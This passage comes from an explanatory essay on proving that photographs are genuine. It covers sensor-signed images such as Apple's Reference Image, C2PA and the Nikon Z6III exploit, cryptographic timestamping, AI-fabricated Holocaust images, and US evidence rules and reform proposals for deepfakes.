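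5. Development: if the owner asks for a reference image, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple built for processing personal data. They check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network also scores how closely the data resembles the output of a real Apple sensor.
6. Finished picture: each pixel of the raw data records only one colour, so the servers estimate the other two. They then adjust the tones and compress the picture, and Apple's signing service signs the result.

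The owner gets an ordinary, editable picture and a reference image that can't be edited. If someone removes a bystander from the ordinary picture, the bystander still appears in the reference image. A C2PA history lists the edits, whereas Apple lets people compare the two versions. This comparison doesn't rely on the editing program, but a viewer could overlook a small change.

Apple's comparison with film is apt up to a point. Unlike a film negative, a digital one can be copied perfectly. But Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, explains that the phone moves the digital negative to the deleted photos after development and erases it after 30 days unless the owner saves it. Once it is erased, everyone has to rely on Apple's signature and the checks its servers made. A photographer who expects a dispute should keep the negative so that someone can repeat those checks.

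**Privacy.** Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't use it to tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. This protects a photographer who has reason to hide from the people in the picture. Rechsteiner reports that outside experts can inspect the server software, and that a tamper-proof public log records every version in use. According to a privacy notice in a test version of iOS, described in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), Apple would receive sensor data, a hash and the result of the assessment, but not the raw photograph.

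Apple can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor, including pictures it has already approved. It can do this without looking at what the pictures show, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the reason for revocation: "no security system is perfect".

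**Availability.** The mode is optional and works only with the main camera. When it announced the phone, Apple (2026) gave a starting price of $1,199 and said that regulatory requirements would keep the feature out of China at launch. People in the European Union could develop and view reference images but not take them. Viewing requires the 2026 version of Apple's phone, tablet or computer operating system, and other companies can add a viewer to their apps on those systems.

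These limits exclude most people who happen to film an important event. A politician could dismiss their pictures as unsigned, which would be a new form of the liar's dividend.

### How well the design answers its critics

Sam Gregory of WITNESS, the organisation that had experts examine the Netanyahu coffee video, has argued for such a camera mode for more than a decade. He also helped analyse the possible harms of C2PA, and Apple briefed him before the launch. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls the approach "the most reliable yet seen" for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. He praises Apple for signing in the sensor, separating trust in the picture from the photographer's identity, and preparing for failures. He also likes that the system does not collect location data, which can be inaccurate and endanger the photographer.

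Unlike the signature check, which either passes or fails, the neural network's score is probabilistic. If pictures from one sensor drift too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke the credentials on all of them. Apple keeps the model's workings private, which Gregory finds defensible because publishing them would help attackers, but this secrecy means outsiders can't easily measure the model's mistakes. If it wrongly rejected one sensor in 100,000 and ten million people used the mode, 100 of them would lose the credentials on their genuine photographs.

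InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports three objections from developers who discussed the design online: someone can photograph a screen, the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and identity checks may be the wrong use for the system. Inspectable software and a public log reduce the need to trust Apple about anonymity, but most photographers will never inspect either. Photographing a screen is a more serious attack on the evidence because it requires no access to Apple's servers.

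### Google's Pixel and the CAIM-1

The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones adds C2PA credentials to ordinary photographs without a special mode. This gives Google an advantage over Apple when something happens unexpectedly, because a bystander rarely has time to think about provenance. Apple also criticises C2PA for tying pictures to the public identity of a person or device. Some cameras carry that risk, but the standard doesn't require such a link. A phone can avoid it by using a new key and certificate for every picture, as Google designed the Pixel 10 to do.

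Google combines credentials with SynthID, a hidden watermark in AI-generated or AI-edited material. A credential supports a claim that a camera took the picture, while a watermark can show that software made or changed it. Apple said in September that it would add SynthID to most edited images in a later update. A forger can use a generator that adds no watermark, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

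The CAIM-1, a dedicated camera reported as a prototype in November 2026, has a built-in security chip meant to help photographers and film-makers authenticate pictures and footage (Templado, 2026, *Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine*). Hively (2026), in *This prototype camera is fighting the good fight against AI photography*, compares the camera's proof of origin to a "silicon fingerprint".

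Protecting video takes much more computation than protecting a photograph. A 4K frame has about 8.3 million pixels, so a camera recording 30 frames a second handles roughly 250 million pixels a second. The CAIM-1 needs fans to keep its processor from slowing down while it records and does the cryptographic calculations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Noctua fans prevent the CAIM1 ‘Anti-AI’ 4K camera from throttling*. The design may prove sound, but researchers have had little chance to attack it, and they took only about a week to find a serious flaw in a Nikon camera.

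### The Nikon that signed a picture it had not taken

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a software update that added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how the photographer Adam Horshack soon found a way round them. He switched on signing in only one of his two Z6III cameras. He photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with the other, then moved the memory card to the signing camera.

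The Z6III has a multiple-exposure mode that can lay a new photograph over a raw file already on the card. Horshack used a raw file from another camera and left the lens cap on for the new exposure, which came out black, so everything visible in the combined picture came from the other camera. The Z6III still signed the picture, which then passed the online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials.

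Horshack used an ordinary camera feature to bring in a picture from outside, and the signing software accepted the result. He did not have to steal a key or break a hash. A signature inside the sensor should prevent this attack, because the sensor signs its own pixels before any software can combine them with something else.

He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He converted the picture to Nikon's raw format, inserted it into a file from the second camera and used the same multiple-exposure trick. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, so an examiner looking for traces of a photographed screen would have found none.

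Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains why this was not enough:

- Cameras in use: a Z6III lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. An owner who stayed disconnected could go on signing pictures.
- Checking tools: the available tools did not check for revocation by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. When he forced them to check, the pictures failed.

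Nikon could not fix the second problem because other developers maintain the tools. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

Revocation also penalised honest users. Nikon told early customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance. Nobody could tell a genuine photograph taken that week from a forgery by its signature, so the owner had to rely on the evidence available for any unsigned picture.

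Apple can revoke one picture at a time, which would do less damage, provided it knows which pictures are false. Apple also supplies both the signing service and the viewing software in its own systems, so it doesn't have to persuade other developers to check for revocation there. Neither advantage helps someone who has only a screenshot of the picture.

### Telling a scene from a screen

A signature can't rule out rephotographing any more than a raw file can, because the camera really did take the picture of the screen.

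Apple's sensor analysis looks for data that its hardware should not produce. This could catch a forger who inserts invented pixels. It may not catch one who photographs a screen, because the sensor is working normally. Gregory points out that Apple's paper does not specify whether the analysis also looks for photographed screens. Apps for human rights workers and journalists have included checks for this for some time, so Apple could plausibly do the same.

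Sony says that with its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera records information at capture that can distinguish a real, three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. This resembles the stereo test on the Oswald photographs, except that the photographer doesn't need to take a second picture from another position.

A camera can measure depth with a single lens by comparing the light that enters through its left and right sides. The two views differ slightly, and the difference in shift between objects at distances *z*₁ and *z*₂ is approximately:

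shift = *f* × *b* × (1/*z*₁ − 1/*z*₂)

Here *f* is the focal length and *b* is the separation between the two viewpoints. With a focal length of 50 millimetres and a separation of 10 millimetres, the shift between a face at two metres and a wall at four is 0.125 millimetres, or about 25 pixels if each pixel is 0.005 millimetres wide. For hills at two and four kilometres, the shift is a thousand times smaller, or one-fortieth of a pixel. A depth test would work well for a portrait, but a distant landscape would look as flat as a screen. Failing to find depth is therefore much weaker evidence of forgery when everything in the picture is far away.

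A forger can also build a scene with depth. The first Cottingley picture, for example, would have passed a depth test because the paper fairies stood in front of a real girl. The test makes forgery harder because the forger has to arrange objects in front of the lens, but it can't establish what those objects are.

Sony says its Camera Verify reports, which summarise the results for a particular picture, cover how the photograph was made and not whether "what the photo is claimed to show is true". In December 2026, Sony's system covered still pictures but not video.

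### Getting the credentials to the reader

Credentials can fail without an attack if they never reach the person looking at the picture. Social networks and websites commonly shrink and recompress uploads, which changes the file so that the old hash no longer matches. The process may also discard the manifest. A screenshot also omits the manifest. A platform that wants to preserve the history has to keep the manifest, record its own changes and let people see the result.

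Support for the standard has grown unevenly. Leica and Nikon began adding it to cameras in 2022, Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, and LinkedIn supported it by early 2025. In June that year, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reported on two weeks of using a Chrome tool from the software company Digimarc that displays credentials on web pages. PetaPixel found the tool "mostly useless" and blamed the standard's disjointed rollout, not the software.

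That is one publication's experience from before the Pixel 10 and Apple's system, but it illustrates why progress is slow. Photographers gain little from signing pictures if publishers strip the credentials, and publishers have little reason to display credentials while few pictures have them. Apple's separate format may increase the number of signed pictures without helping software that supports only C2PA.

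A photographer can upload a picture to Sony's Camera Verify, get a report with its own web address, and post that address beside the picture. The report is stored separately, so it isn't affected when a platform recompresses the picture. But readers have to open the report and check that it matches the picture they are looking at, because anyone can put a genuine address beside a different photograph. They also have to trust Sony's website.

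The photographer chooses much of what appears in Sony's report, including how much to disclose about editing. This protects sources and unpublished work, but the report may leave out something a sceptical reader would want to know. Sony charges $24.99 a year for the signing licence and $7.99 a month for 30 reports. A free plan normally allows one report a month. These prices are small for a news agency but may put off an occasional photographer.

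### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Camera signatures are also secure only if attackers cannot solve the mathematical problems behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers as well. They did not name any affected algorithm.

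It is therefore not publicly known whether the discoveries allow anyone to forge a camera's signature. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave the most specific advice and said he had been briefed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him telling people to assume the warning covers "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", which would include most digital signatures in use. But Prince was urging people to prepare and could not give details. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies' statement does not specify whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected.

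The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. British officials also saw no immediate threat. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

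If an attack on a camera's signature method became practical, an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one and use it to give a generated picture a valid signature from a real camera. Revoking one certificate would help little, because every key of the same type and size would be vulnerable. Signatures on older photographs would also become unreliable, since a forger in 2030 could sign a new picture with the key of a camera sold in 2026. An archive can protect its existing files by signing them again with a stronger method before the attack becomes practical.

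Apple is better prepared than most for a forger who can break RSA, because it signs finished reference images with both RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, a method from NIST's post-quantum standards. The forger would still have to defeat the second signature. Rechsteiner reports that, as of September, Apple believed no other company offered this protection for provenance. The sensor and Secure Enclave signatures must also resist forgery, because Apple's servers use them to determine which negatives to develop.

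Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027. Camera makers may need longer. Manufacturers can update the software on cameras already in use, but the cameras' security chips may not support the new methods, and many owners never install updates.

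## Proving when a record was made

Replacing a camera's signature with a stronger one helps only if the owner can show that the picture already existed before anyone could forge the old signature. Any claim about a date has two parts, an earliest possible time and a latest, and each needs its own evidence. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, give the rule for both:

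- Lower bound: a record that includes something nobody could have predicted before a certain moment was made after that moment.
- Upper bound: a record that caused an event other people could observe, such as its deposit in a library, was made before that event.

In the Oswald photographs, the newspapers set the lower bound and the dated signature on one print set the upper.

### A newspaper in the picture

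The Red Brigades, an Italian militant group, kidnapped the politician Aldo Moro in March 1978. On 18 April a communiqué in the group's name announced that his body was in Lake Duchessa. According to l'Unità (2003), a criminal named Toni Chichiarelli had forged the communiqué. The kidnappers replied with a Polaroid of Moro holding a copy of *La Repubblica* with the headline "Moro murdered?". The headline was a response to the false announcement, so the picture could hardly be older than 18 April. The kidnappers released it by 21 April, which leaves a window of about three days in which it could have been taken.

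*Le tre foto di Moro* (Belpoliti and Scianna, 2018) reports that the investigating judge asked two technicians whether the kidnappers' picture of Moro was a photomontage. Belpoliti and Scianna add that a genuine picture showed only that Moro was alive when the kidnappers took it, since they could have killed him straight afterwards rather than the following month, as they did.

A composite defeats the newspaper test because the newspaper dates only the finished picture. If someone pastes today's front page into a year-old portrait, the picture was made today, but the person in it may have died months ago. In 1978 a forger had to join the two images by hand, and a technician could look for the join. A generator can now produce the hostage and the newspaper together in a single image.

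Investigators faced this problem in February 2026, when Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of an American television presenter, disappeared from her home in Arizona. Her family asked for proof that she was alive. *AI complicates proof of life in the search for Savannah Guthrie's mother* (Lonsdorf, 2026) reported that a photo of someone holding that day's newspaper was now fairly easy to fake, while a video filmed from several angles was still much harder. PBS News' *Savannah Guthrie's demand for mom's proof of life is complicated* reported that police had not said they had received any deepfakes of Guthrie.

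Fake kidnappers sometimes send altered photographs in messages that soon disappear, to give relatives less time to notice a missing scar or tattoo, according to the FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025). A private question is a better test than a photograph of the hostage with a newspaper, because the kidnappers can't prepare the answer before they hear the question and probably need the hostage to supply it.

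### Linking timestamps together

Long before computers, people had ways to show that a record was made no later than a certain date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) mentions inventors who kept notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages and had a notary stamp them regularly, and people who posted letters to themselves and left them sealed. The notebook is better evidence, because anyone can post themselves an unsealed envelope and put the letter in later.

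Haber and Stornetta wanted to date digital files without having to trust whoever issued the date. A timestamping service could keep a copy of every file, but it would see private material, need a great deal of storage and still be able to lie. Sending the service only a hash solves the first two problems. Their solution to the third was to link each timestamp to the ones before and after it. Suppose Alice registers a file at 10:00, Bob at 10:02 and Carol at 10:05:

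1. Request: Bob sends the service the hash of his photograph.
2. Certificate: the service sends Bob a signed certificate with a serial number, the time, his client number and his hash. The certificate also includes Alice's time, client number and hash, and a further hash that links her entry to all the earlier ones.
3. Next client: when Carol makes her request, the service puts Bob's details in her certificate and gives Bob her client number.
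4. Challenge: someone who doubts Bob's date asks Carol for her certificate and checks that it contains his hash. They can continue to the client after Carol, or go back to Alice.

In symbols, the *n*th certificate is:

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ), where *L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*L*ₙ₋₁))

Here *t* is the time, *id* the client number, *y* the hash of the file, *L* the linking information and *H* the service's hash function.

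If someone bribes the service to backdate a picture to 10:01, the picture's hash would have to appear in Bob's certificate, but Bob already has his certificate and it contains Alice's hash. The service also can't issue a certificate for next week, because that certificate would have to include hashes that clients have not yet sent. It could still invent a chain of imaginary clients so long that anyone checking it would give up.

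In Haber and Stornetta's other scheme, which needs no central service, the file's own hash selects several clients at random, and each of them signs and dates the file. To get a false date, someone would have to keep altering the file until its hash selected only dishonest clients. If one client in ten were dishonest and each file needed 12 signatures, that would take about a trillion attempts on average.

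### The hash in The New York Times

Publishing the chain's latest hash prevents the service from replacing the chain later. Bayer and colleagues also found a way to cover many files with one published hash. With four files, the service combines the first two files' hashes into one new hash, does the same with the other two, and then combines the results into a single hash. The owner of the first file needs to keep only the file, the second file's hash, the combined hash of the other pair, and the order for combining them. With about a million files, each owner would need only 20 extra hashes. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the final hash in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm.

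Surety, a company that grew out of this research, put the idea into practice in 1995 with a small classified advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times*, as Haber recalls in the interview *Genesis of Blockchain*. The law blog Letters Blogatory describes finding the ad's string of characters and wondering if it was a message for a spy.

To check a file, someone calculates its hash, combines it with the saved hashes and compares the result with the printed one. They don't need Surety's help, because libraries around the world, including the Library of Congress, keep the newspaper, according to Surety's *Our Technology*. To change a printed hash, a forger would have to replace every copy. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) notes that two conflicting copies would be enough to expose the change.

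The trust anchor for this digital system is therefore ink on paper. Anyone who looks up the advertisement on a website loses much of the benefit, since they are relying on another digital file. They need to see the paper or microfilm, or ask someone they trust to look.

Surety printed a hash in an advertisement once a week. The company says that nobody, including itself, can backdate a timestamp, which is a fair description of entries covered by an advertisement that has already appeared. Because the advertisements were weekly, one alone can prove that a file existed by Sunday, but not by the previous Tuesday. Proving the earlier date requires certificates or other records from that week.

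An attack on the hash function would break the chain, but an attack on RSA would not, because the chain doesn't depend on digital signatures. Bayer and colleagues recommend using a stronger method to timestamp the file and its old certificate together before an attack on the hash function becomes practical. Haber and Stornetta originally proposed renewing the certificate alone, but a forger who could make two files with the same hash might then attach the certificate to the wrong one. An owner can protect a camera's signature in the same way, by timestamping the photograph and its signature together while the signature is still secure.

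### Apple's time window

Apple's Reference mode establishes both bounds when someone takes a picture. The phone regularly requests a signed time token from Apple's timestamp service and keeps the latest one, which sets the lower bound. According to Apple, this happens every 15 minutes on average. After taking the picture, the phone requests a second token for the upper bound, and both are signed with the sensor data. For example:

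- 14:02: the phone receives a time token.
- 14:11: the owner photographs a road accident.
- 14:12: the phone receives the second token.

The tokens prove that the owner took the picture between 14:02 and 14:12, but not that it was exactly 14:11. If the phone had been out of range and had only tokens from 09:40 and 18:30, the window would be 8 hours and 50 minutes, which might be too wide to show whether the accident happened before or after a driver's shift.

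Apple's system places a record's creation within a much narrower window of time than Surety's weekly advertisement does, but people have to trust Apple's clock and keys. Surety's printed hash limits even the company's own ability to change or backdate records later.

Neither system checks whether the picture is true, so a photo of a screen would get an equally valid date. A timestamp also doesn't reveal what else its owner registered, so someone could timestamp a hundred predictions and publish only the one that came true.

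### Why older archives are valuable

An upper bound is especially useful when it predates the technology a forgery would have required. If a library book from 1975 is genuine, its pictures can't have come from an image generator. Haber and Stornetta describe some documents as "tamper-unpredictable", meaning nobody had the knowledge or motive to alter them until long after they were made. A photographer who gave an archive 500 negatives in 1985 could not have known which of them would matter in 2026.

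Suppose that half of a group of disputed historical pictures are genuine, 45% are AI-generated and 5% are older fakes. If genuine pictures and older fakes are equally likely to have a reliable deposit date from 1985, finding such a date for a picture raises the probability that it is genuine from 50% to 50 / 55, or about 91%. The remaining 9% is the probability that it is an older fake, since people staged scenes and combined photographs long before computers.

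Published books and newspapers usually give the strongest evidence of the latest date a record could have been made, because a forger would have to alter copies in many places. For a single negative, the date may depend on one accession record, the archive's note of when an item arrived and who supplied it. If that record is missing, examiners can test the materials, but old materials don't prove that the negative was deposited early.

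### Fabricated photographs of the Holocaust

Museums and historians have used original photographs and records to expose AI-made pictures of Nazi camps. In 2025 the Auschwitz museum objected to a Facebook page called 90's History, which had made AI portraits of victims using names and biographical details from the museum's posts. The Jerusalem Post shows one portrait beside the museum's photograph. The museum also reported the page to Facebook's owner, Meta, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*.

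A fake that copies a known photograph can be compared directly with the original, but invented scenes and people are harder to disprove. In Ynetnews' *AI-generated Holocaust images pose a new threat to historical truth*, the historian Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann examined one such picture, which supposedly showed a Polish nurse carrying a smiling girl at the Ravensbrück camp. He compared it with an SS album of 92 photographs of the camp from 1940–41 and with the few pictures taken just after its liberation. The landscape didn't match. The nurse's face also differed from one post to another, and he could find almost no verifiable information about her.

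The mismatched landscape is better evidence than the picture's absence from the album, because 92 photographs can't show everything that happened in a camp. Similarly, a missing name alone doesn't prove that a victim never existed, because the SS destroyed many of Auschwitz's records. Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026) reports that no record exists of Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old shown on a tricycle in a viral picture and said to have died at Auschwitz. The lack of a record is persuasive alongside other signs that the picture is fake.

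Originals can also correct the history of genuine photographs. "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa" is a well-known picture of a wartime execution. Ebbrecht-Hartmann describes how the historian Jürgen Matthäus showed in 2025 that the killing took place on 28 July 1941 in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv, not in Vinnitsa.

In January 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter asking social media companies to label AI-made pictures, remove unlabelled ones and stop paying the accounts that spread them. The letter, in the Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), warns that users increasingly doubt authentic documents too. According to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026), the historian Iris Groschek said TikTok had replied that it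 wanted to cut off payments to such accounts, but no American company had answered.

Altered pictures can also enter reference collections. Taylor (2026), in *AI-Altered Family Photos*, interviews the genealogist Jen Schaefer, who found that a stranger had altered photographs of her grandparents with AI and uploaded them to Find a Grave, a website of burial records. Schaefer knew what her grandparents looked like, but in fifty years a researcher may have only the website unless the family keeps the original prints and notes who is in them.

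### Forged files, lost originals and the cost of checking

An old archive can contain documents that were added recently. In the 1990s the British fraudster John Drewe planted forged documents in the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum to give fake modern paintings a convincing history. Buyers who checked the paintings' provenance could then find his documents in trusted archives. An examiner therefore has to ask when each item entered a file as well as when the archive opened the file.

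An archive can make later insertions easier to detect by hashing scans of its holdings and accession register, listing the hashes in a log and timestamping the log. Haber and Stornetta suggest that businesses do this with each day's documents. A document added later would be missing from the log, and a hash without a matching document would reveal a loss. But a forgery planted before the log was made would be logged along with the genuine documents.

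Preservation is expensive even before anyone asks to see an original. A foundation that supports the Auschwitz Museum spent 24 million złoty on preservation there in 2025 and has spent more than 172 million since 2012. These sums cover much more than photographs and don't include the time or travel of people who come to examine them.

Checking a picture also takes much longer than generating one. Groschek said that some sites were posting AI-made Holocaust content once a minute. If a historian needed an hour to compare one picture with the surviving originals, one such site could post another 60 in that time. Archives can spend that hour on a picture in a court case or a textbook, but not on everything in a Facebook feed.

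## Whether to trust the object or the witness

A US judge can let a jury see a photograph if a witness vouches for what it shows, or if someone demonstrates that the process that made it was reliable. Now that images are easy to generate, an old argument has revived over which kind of evidence deserves more trust.

### Two ways to admit a photograph

A cashier who saw a man rob her shop can testify that a photograph of the robbery fairly and accurately shows what she saw. Lawyers call this pictorial testimony. In theory the photograph only illustrates her testimony, as a diagram would, so she doesn't need to know who took it or with what camera.

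If the man breaks in at night, nobody can testify that way. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) explains that surveillance cameras led courts to adopt a second approach, the "silent witness" theory. Under this theory, a picture is evidence in its own right if the process that created it was reliable. The shop's owner might testify that the camera ran all night, that its clock was correct and that she copied the file the next morning.

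The first case relies on a person and the second on a process. The cashier may lie, or she may honestly approve a generated picture because it resembles what she remembers. The camera's file doesn't depend on anyone's recollection, but someone may have replaced it before the owner copied it.

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authentication, whether a party relies on the object or a witness. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to believe it is genuine, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves.

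### The spirit photographer

Cheng takes much of his history from Jennifer Mnookin's *The Image of Truth* (1998), which recounts the 1869 hearing of William Mumler. In New York, Mumler sold portraits that showed the pale figure of a dead person beside the sitter. A city marshal posed as a customer, and prosecutors accused Mumler of fraud. Photographers described several ways to produce such a ghost, including exposing the same plate twice. The showman P. T. Barnum brought a portrait of himself with Abraham Lincoln's ghost, which a photographer had made to show how easy the trick was.

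Mumler's customers swore that they recognised their dead relatives in his photographs. The judge suspected trickery but released Mumler because the prosecution had not proved its case.

Barnum's portrait showed that someone could fake a ghost, but it didn't show that Mumler had done so. The customers' recognition of their relatives was also poor evidence, however sincere, because a blurred figure in a trick photograph can look like many different people.

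According to Mnookin, courts treated photographs as illustrations partly because judges worried that an apparently perfect picture might take over the jury's job, and that evidence which seemed to prove itself would push witnesses aside. Another reason was that judges already had established ways of dealing with maps and diagrams. Cheng thinks the resulting theory was backwards while photographs were hard to fake, since in practice jurors believed the cashier because the picture supported her.

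### What counts as an original in court

The original-document rule, also called the best evidence rule, requires a party who wants to prove what a document, recording or photograph contains to produce the original. Under the federal rules:

- The original of a photograph includes the negative or a print from it.
- For electronic data, any printout that accurately reflects the data is an original.
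- A duplicate is normally acceptable too, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair.
- If the original is lost, other evidence is allowed unless the party offering it lost or destroyed the original in bad faith.

The rule seldom affects pictorial testimony, because the cashier is testifying to what she saw and the photograph only helps her explain it. It matters more for the burglary, where the picture is the only evidence of the man's face.

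A print made last week from a 1972 negative is legally an original, though collectors wouldn't buy it as a vintage print. The negatives that Goodman-Wilson made by photographing a television would also qualify as originals. The rule guards against errors and fraud in copying, but it doesn't cover what was in front of the lens.

The negative's greater value was that it gave the other side something to examine. *The Admissibility of Digital Photographs in Criminal Cases* (Nagosky, 2005) quotes a 1998 article by Judge Victor Bianchini and Harvey Bass, who wrote that an opponent could always demand, "Show me the negative", whereas a digital picture might have no traceable origin. Nagosky advised police to preserve the original image and account for it from its creation until the trial. A chain of custody can replace some of what a negative offers, but it depends on the honesty of the people who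 keep it.

### The photographs of O. J. Simpson's shoes

The families of Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman sued the former football player O. J. Simpson over their murders, and the civil trial began in 1996. The killer had left bloody prints from an uncommon model of Bruno Magli shoe. Simpson denied ever owning a pair, but a photograph by Harry Scull seemed to show him wearing them at a football game in September 1993.

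The defence called Robert Groden, a former consultant to the congressional committee that investigated the Oswald photographs. He testified that Scull's picture was a forgery and listed what he took to be signs of tampering. A former FBI examiner, testifying for the families, found no such signs. Besides this conflicting testimony, the jurors had the negative's history to consider.

The families' lawyers then produced 30 more pictures of Simpson at the same game, taken by another photographer, E. J. Flammer. A Buffalo Bills publication had printed one of them in November 1993, about seven months before the murders. In February 1997 the jury found Simpson liable for the deaths.

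The new pictures were more useful than a third expert would have been. Anyone who still believed in a forgery had to explain how the forger had also altered another photographer's film. The published picture was even harder to explain as a fake, because it was published in November 1993, when nobody had a reason to fake photographs of Simpson's shoes. The pictures contradicted his claim that he had never owned the shoes, though they could not show what he wore on the night of the murders.

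### Cheng's case for leaving the rules alone

Cheng argues that people start with a rough estimate of how often others forge a given kind of evidence. This estimate affects the prior odds in the formula used earlier. Forgery is rarer when it is difficult, so technology can change which evidence people trust. For example, a printed letterhead was harder to fake than a handwritten note until cheap colour printing made the letterhead easier to fake.

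On this view, deepfakes are another such change. As jurors learn how easy they are to make, they will trust recordings less and pay more attention to whoever presents them. Pictorial testimony would then make sense again. Cheng quotes the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who wrote in 1904 that a photograph was nothing "except so far as it has a human being's credit to support it". If detection software improves or phones digitally sign their pictures, photographs will keep some value as evidence apart from the witness's word.

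Cheng sees no need for new rules, because lawyers can already cross-examine witnesses and call experts, and judges can warn jurors to be careful. Courts mostly handle eyewitness identifications this way, even though jurors tend to overestimate how accurate they are.

His argument depends on jurors adjusting by the right amount, and the appropriate prior varies from case to case. A bank's security footage deserves more trust than a recording that an angry former spouse produces during a custody dispute, and a juror equally suspicious of both would probably misjudge at least one.

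Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a more basic objection. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier write that the evidence rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for trials to work, or at least know when they can't. The volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' test knew some clips would be fake but still missed nearly half of the generated ones.

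Under Cheng's theory, jurors could distrust the video and judge the witness instead, so they wouldn't need to spot fakes. But Cheng cites research showing that people can't detect lies from demeanour. Relying on witnesses therefore replaces one difficult judgment with another, although lawyers can cross-examine a witness, unlike a video, and may expose a contradiction in the witness's story.

An honest witness can also be wrong. Suppose a woman testifies that she recognises her brother's voice on a recording. If she always recognised his real voice but mistook 80% of clones for it, the rate in the study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, her testimony would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. A close relative may do better than the people in that study, but her confidence would not be evidence of that.

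Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, thinks courts can handle this problem without changing the rules. According to Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), she suggests that judges let a witness authenticate a recording only if the witness was at the scene. Only a minority of courts read the rule that way. The cashier could still vouch for a picture of the robbery, but the woman who recognises her brother's voice could not authenticate the recording unless she had heard the conversation.

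### Proposals for a stricter test

Critics of the present rules want judges to do more before a jury sees a disputed recording. Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm, whose proposal is the best known, argue that people find it hard to disregard a convincing fake once they have seen it. Under their rule, the opponent would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that someone had used AI to alter or fabricate the evidence. After that showing, the evidence would be admissible only if "its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the party challenging it (quoted in NAPCO's *The End of Reality*, 2025).

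When judges weigh the value of evidence against its prejudice, they normally exclude it only if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the value. For suspected fakes, Grossman and Grimm would reverse this default and admit the evidence only if its value outweighs the prejudice. Their test is awkward to apply because a video of a defendant confessing, for example, is extremely valuable if genuine and extremely prejudicial if fake, so a judge can't weigh the two without first estimating whether it is genuine.

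Under Rebecca Delfino's proposal, a party offering a recording would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic before the jury could see it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a video is genuine, but accepts that a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50%. The existing rule would let the jury see the video, while Delfino's would keep it out. Her proposal would protect jurors from more fakes, but it would also keep some genuine recordings from them and require more work from judges.

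John LaMonaca would instead require corroboration. This fits the Simpson trial and the checks on the Netanyahu video, where the best evidence came from someone other than the original photographer. The corroboration has to be independent, because a forger can easily generate a second picture to match the first. But people often record threats and abuse because nobody else is there, so a strict requirement could exclude the only evidence a victim has.

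| Rule or proposal | What the party offering a disputed recording must do |
|---|---|
| Present Rule 901 | Offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Grossman and Grimm | After a credible challenge, show that its value outweighs its prejudicial effect |
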